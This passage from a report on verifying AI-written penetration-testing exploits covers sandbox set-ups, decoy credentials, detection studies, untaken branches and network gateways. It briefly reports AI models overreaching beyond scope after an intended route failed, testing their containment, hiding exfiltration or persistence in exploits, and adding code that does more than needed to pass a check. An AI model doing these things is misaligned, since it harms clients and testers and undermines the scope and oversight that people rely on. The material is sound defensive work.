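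A gap in the description is weak evidence of intent. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists explanations that contradict the code as an ordinary failure of coding agents. Wu and colleagues, whose classifier labels some differences as hostile, stress that the labels describe the code, not anyone's state of mind.

A tester may also blame the model for something the tester requested. Suppose a red team member asks a model for an exploit that adds a user account, so that the team can get back in after a restart. Later that day, the tester asks for "a final, tidied version". The client discovers the account a month later, and the tester says that the AI must have added it. Comparing the code with only the second request would support that claim, but the full conversation would show that the tester asked for the account. If the second request had also said "and drop the account", the model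 would be at fault for leaving it in.

Neither side holds all the records that could settle such a dispute.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | The tester, and the provider if it retains data | Whether the tester requested the function or agreed to it |
| The file as delivered | The same | Whether anyone changed it afterward |
| Web pages and files the model read | Either or both, depending on where the agent ran | Whether the function came from planted or copied material |
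| Model version and other users' results | The provider | Whether other testers received the same function |
| The specification and the owner's permission | The tester and the client | What the scope allowed |
| Later edits, commands and network logs | The tester | What ran, when and against which machines |

The provider can't see what happens to a script after delivery. A colleague of the tester might add the account by hand, or merge the script with an older one that creates it. The tester could also edit their saved copy of the conversation, and under zero data retention the provider may have no copy of its own to compare it with.

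A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, can solve part of this problem. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) ties the approval of a skill to the hashes of its files, so any later change cancels the approval. A tester could record the hashes of the conversation, the specification and the delivered script, and send them to the client before running anything. The hashes can't prove that the tester saved the conversation honestly, but the client could use them to detect whether anyone rewrote it after something went wrong.

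## Tests of sandboxed execution: running the exploit and recording what it does

Comparing an exploit with its specification requires a list of what the code does, and the most direct way to get one is to run the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records a program's actions. Encoding that hides a command from someone reading the code matters less here, because the command must be decoded before it can run. The drawback is that the tester has to run unknown code.

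The two Mythos 5 incidents reported in the summer of 2026 show that the harm code does depends heavily on where it runs. A GitHub user ran the model's code in an isolated container and lost nothing, but a security vendor lost real credentials when its scanner ran the model's malicious PyPI package.

Running the package was a reasonable check. The mistake was to run it where real credentials were within reach.

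### A laboratory for the hostname job

A sound set-up for the hostname job has five parts:

- **A disposable tester machine.** This is a virtual machine that the tester resets before each run. It holds Python and the script, but no real keys, passwords or client notes.
- **A copy of the target.** A second virtual machine runs the same vulnerable version of the web application as the lab server.
- **Decoy neighbors.** Two or three machines at the next addresses offer a simple web page and log every contact. The script has no reason to contact them.
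- **A simulated internet.** One machine answers every name lookup and web request, and keeps what it receives. It has no route to the real internet.
- **Marked credentials.** Fake SSH keys, cloud keys and browser passwords sit in the usual places, each with a unique value. The laboratory raises an alarm if one appears in network traffic or if anyone tries to log in with it, and the value tells the tester which file the script read.

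Virtual machines are safer than containers for running exploits. A container shares its host's kernel, so an exploit for a kernel flaw could affect the host too.

*EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that copy malware into their own skills, used a smaller version of this setup. The researchers removed all of the host's settings except the key for the AI model and filled a temporary home folder with fake SSH, cloud and Docker credentials. The malware sent what it stole to a server on the same machine, and the server logged every request.

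A sandbox with open internet access can record a theft without preventing it. In *Pack-A-Mal*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) demonstrated their tool on a malicious package that they had modified to steal more files. The tool recorded the package's commands and connections while the attacker's server received an SSH key from the sandbox. The researchers left simulated services for future work.

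A working copy of the target may be the hardest part to get. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, asked eight people to reproduce 150 known flaws from published reports. They could reproduce only 42 directly, mainly because the vulnerable software was hard to set up or the report left out details. Combining several reports and getting help from a language model raised the success rate to 78.7%.

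A tester without a copy of the target can use a stand-in that logs the script's request and sends back a plausible reply. This shows what the script does on the tester's machine, but the payload it sends never runs.

A model may also offer to write the practice target, as one did in OpenAI's React demonstration. Installing the vulnerable version of the software from its publisher is better. The model's server would be another program to review, and a simplified server might lack the features that a hidden payload would use.

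### What each record reveals

OpenSSF's open-source *Package Analysis* project runs packages from public registries and records the files each package accesses, the addresses it connects to and the commands it runs. Most of this information comes from system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. For an exploit, the tester needs these records from both the machine running it and the target.

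| Record | Kind of function it can reveal | What the hostname job should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Connections and name lookups from the tester's machine | Exfiltration, callback, broader targeting | One connection, to the target |
| Connections and name lookups from the target | The same three | Only the reply to the tester |
| Files read on the tester's machine | Preparation for exfiltration | Python's own files and the script |
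| Changed files, new accounts and scheduled tasks on both machines | Persistence | An entry in the target's web log |
| New processes on both machines | Any of the four | The hostname command, perhaps with a shell to start it |
| Contacts logged by the decoy neighbors | Broader targeting | None |

Encryption can hide the contents of the script's traffic but not its destination. *SandyClaw*, a commercial sandbox for agent skills, decrypts such traffic, according to *Trust Me, Import This* (2026). For the hostname job, the destination is usually enough to detect a violation, because the specification allows only one address.

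Computers also do things on their own, such as checking for updates. The tester can separate this background activity from the exploit's effects by first sending the target an ordinary web request, recording everything for the same length of time, and subtracting that record from the exploit's. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate comparison for agent skills. It runs each task four times, with and without the skill, and with and without a decoy such as a fake credential. An effect counts against the skill only if it is absent from the matching run without the skill, the action finished, the skill's code explains it, and the advertised task doesn't need it.

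If the tester runs the script from the earlier worked comparison with every machine switched on, the record shows the web request, the hostname command, the reply and the undeclared scheduled task on the target. Restarting the target would also show what the task does. But the decoy neighbors log nothing, because the script tries the next address only when the lab server does not answer.

### Detection rates for packages, programs and skills

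By the time OpenSSF launched its project in 2022, it had run new packages from PyPI and npm for a month and found more than 200 malicious ones. Brown and Wheeler (2022) were modest about this result in *Introducing Package Analysis*, noting that most of the packages ran a simple script during installation that sent back a few details, such as the machine's name, and made no attempt to hide it. They thought researchers hoping for bug bounties had probably written most of the packages.

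Later studies measured both detection and false alarms. In *QUT-DV25*, Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2025) ran 14,271 Python packages, about half of them malicious, and trained classifiers on the records. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) collected sandbox reports for about 91,000 Windows programs and tested several ways of judging them. Guo and colleagues' comparison of npm detectors included one tool that runs packages, Packj in trace mode.

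| Study | How the tool judged the record | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Fixed rules about sensitive actions | 95.5% | 64% |
| Mehedi and colleagues | A classifier trained on earlier records | 95.3% | 3.2% |
| Saul and colleagues | Gemini 3 reading each report | 96.2% | 8.8% |
| Saul and colleagues | Rules written by Gemini 3, which also judged unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
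| Saul and colleagues | The same, plus a classifier that reads the program file | 96.4% | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues | Comparison of runs with and without the skill | 96.1% | 4.2% |

The detection rates are all within three percentage points of each other, while the false-alarm rates range from 0.03% to 64%. The samples differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other, but they suggest that recording an exploit's behavior is easier than judging it. A specification helps with the judging.

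In a study by Saul and colleagues, Gemini labeled a harmless program as malware partly because it changed the computer's proxy settings. When the researchers made that behavior a detection rule and tested it on 7,006 harmless programs, it flagged 158 of them. They kept only the rules that flagged none of the 7,006, which left 8,648 of the original 13,998. Testing rules for exploits in the same way would require a collection of records from exploits without hidden payloads, but no such collection seems to exist.

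None of the studies tested exploits, but Mehedi and colleagues came across legitimate packages that behave suspiciously, as all of an authorized tester's tools do. Their classifier flagged 11 of 1,000 recent PyPI packages that had passed as harmless. Five were false alarms. The other six did suspicious things, and PyPI removed four but kept PySocks and escposprinter, which both have legitimate uses. PySocks can hide network traffic, and escposprinter includes a tool that attackers often use for backdoors.

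It is less clear how much running the code adds to reading it. In the same study, a classifier of the same type caught 93.4% of the malicious packages from their code alone, with 2.9% false alarms. Running the packages raised detection by about two percentage points.

The gain is much larger when the code is disguised. Li and colleagues compared their tool, *SkillSentry*, with several that only read a skill's files. On one collection of ordinary malicious skills, the best of these tools caught 98.7% and *SkillSentry* caught 94.7%. On four sets of disguised skills, the same file-reading tool caught between 0% and 22%, while *SkillSentry* caught between 76% and 100%. However, *SkillSentry*'s false-alarm rate reached 18% on one set. The environments were also simulated by a language model and may be more forgiving than real machines.

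*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a two-stage check that runs a skill in a sandbox only if a first review and a separate marketplace scanner have both flagged it. This saves effort across a large marketplace, but a skill that either check misses never reaches the sandbox. Packj's trace mode took about 18 seconds per package, so a tester with one exploit has time to run it in a sandbox regardless of what static analysis found.

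### Whether a test that the exploit works would notice anything else

Automatic exploit generators already run their own output. *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that takes a written report of a flaw in an npm package and asks a language model for an exploit. The tool runs the exploit and, if it fails, returns the errors and other details to the model to try again. It produced working exploits for 395 of 560 known flaws (71%), at an average cost of about two cents each.

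To decide whether an exploit works, *PoCGen* looks for one agreed effect for each type of flaw:

- For a flaw that lets an outsider run commands, the exploit must start a particular harmless program, which writes a file.
- For a flaw that exposes files outside the permitted folder, it must reach a planted file called flag.txt.
- For a flaw that makes a text search extremely slow, a single operation must take longer than 1.5 seconds.

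The tool then checks that the vulnerable function was running when the effect occurred, so an exploit can't pass by producing the effect directly. Finally, it uses a model to judge whether the exploit triggers the flaw described in the report.

These checks all test whether the exploit does what it should. An exploit that started the harmless program and also uploaded the user's SSH keys could pass every one. One of the researchers read each exploit to find false positives, meaning exploits that passed without triggering the flaw properly. The researcher might have noticed an upload, but the paper describes no search for extra effects.

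One of the published exploits has a harmless extra effect. It attacks a package called n158, which fails before reaching the flaw if a certain folder does not exist. After several failed attempts, the model added code that creates the folder, and the exploit passed. The code never deletes the folder, so it stays on the machine of anyone who runs the exploit. The attack needed a folder, but an existing one would probably have worked. A specification comparison would have flagged the new folder so the tester could decide whether to accept it.

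Retrying until the test passes could make such additions more common. Successful exploits took four rounds of refinement on average, and nothing in the process discourages code that does more than necessary.

The remedy should take fairly little work, because *PoCGen* already monitors every file operation when it tests for access to forbidden files. A generator could record file operations, processes and connections for every type of flaw, and accept an exploit only if it produces the required effect and no forbidden ones. GitHub's public advisory database has accepted five of *PoCGen*'s exploits, so people other than the researchers may well run them.

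### Paths that a run does not take

A clean run can miss actions that depend on the date, the machine's name, a file the sandbox lacks, or signs of testing. *DySec* (2025), another study of Python packages, warns of malware that delays its actions until the analysis ends.

The length of the recording therefore matters. Vu and colleagues used their tool's default of 10 seconds. Mehedi and colleagues watched 64 high-risk packages for up to ten minutes, saw no new kinds of behavior after the first two minutes, and settled on 120 seconds for the rest. That is reasonable for thousands of packages, but it can't rule out a payload that waits a day. Mehedi and colleagues also acknowledge that their Linux machines would miss attacks that need Windows, user input or particular command-line options.

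Proofs of concept are in some respects easier to test by running than packages are. SafeDep's *Dynamic Malware Analysis of Open Source Packages at Scale* explains that its sandbox only installs each package, so it misses code that acts when another program calls it. Calling every function in every package would take too long and would require guessing suitable inputs. The hostname script has one purpose, and the tester knows which input it needs and roughly when it should finish. Anything still running after the specification's 30-second limit violates the specification.

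Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of their 6,420 malicious package samples, and only 81 samples tested what kind of environment they were in. That is mildly reassuring about criminals, but it is little evidence about models. A model could write the fallback to a neighboring address as a helpful feature rather than to avoid a test, and an ordinary run would still miss it.

### Varied runs and untaken branches

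The tester can change the conditions and run the script again. For the hostname job, a few variations cover the likeliest cases.

| Change to the laboratory | What it might expose |
|---|---|
| Switch off the target | An attempt on the next address |
| Install the patched version of the web application | Other attacks that the script tries when the first one fails |
| Move the clocks forward | Functions that wait for a date |
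| Remove the marked credentials | Actions that occurred only when there was something to steal |
| Restart both machines after the run | Changes that keep access open |

The first variation reveals the second address in the worked example because a decoy neighbor logs the attempt. It takes about a minute and is probably the most useful extra run, since several models in the incidents and experiments overreached after the intended route failed.

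Repeating an identical run helps only if the code's behavior is partly random. If an extra function ran at random one time in ten, 20 runs would all miss it about 12% of the time. If it ran only on a date next month, no number of identical runs today would reveal it.

A more systematic approach uses the source code to find the branches that no run has taken. Coverage tools mark which lines of a program ran. *PoCGen* gives this information to its model to help it repair failed exploits, but a tester could use it to find and read every line that did not run. In a 40-line hostname script, those lines might be a few error messages and the fallback to another address.

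Li and colleagues automate part of this work. Their tool searches the skill's code for actions that might exceed the advertised task and for the conditions that would trigger them. It then adds only what a condition needs, such as a particular file, and tries again. If it can't reach the suspicious branch, it reports the skill as "unresolved" instead of safe. A tester should do the same with an exploit, and can ask the model for a version without any branch that can't be reached or explained.

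Unnecessary conditions are also easy to spot in a short script. A hostname script doesn't need to read the date or check what kind of machine it is on, so the static analysis may flag such a condition even if the sandbox never satisfies it.

### Network limits during the first real use

The client's network will differ from the laboratory however many variations the tester tries, so the first real run should allow connections only to the agreed target. For the hostname job, the tester's machine would be able to reach only port 443 on the lab server. If the script contained a callback that no sandbox run had triggered, the connection from the tester's machine would still fail.

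The limit should be set on a separate gateway, because code with enough rights on the tester's machine could change a rule set on that machine. The gateway should also log what it blocks. One blocked connection to the neighboring server shows that the script tried to leave its scope, and the tester can stop the job before anything else happens.

AISI is making a similar change after its July incident. It is adding the fine-grained network controls it already used in its other evaluations to its cyber ranges, where staff will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. AISI writes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." Containment of a script likewise should not depend on its author having understood the scope.

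Network limits can't stop a script from changing files on the tester's machine, so the real run should also start from a disposable machine with marked credentials. If a fake cloud key belongs to a real account with no permissions, the cloud provider's log will show any attempt to use it, even weeks later.

The gateway also can't distinguish a permitted command from a forbidden one when both travel to the lab server over the same connection. Once the payload is running on that server, its traffic leaves through the client's network, not the tester's. The tester can ask the client to restrict the server's outgoing connections during the test and to compare the server's accounts, scheduled tasks and running programs before and after. Red teams with permission to attack a whole company network can't limit traffic to one address, but they can block every address outside the company except their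 own servers.
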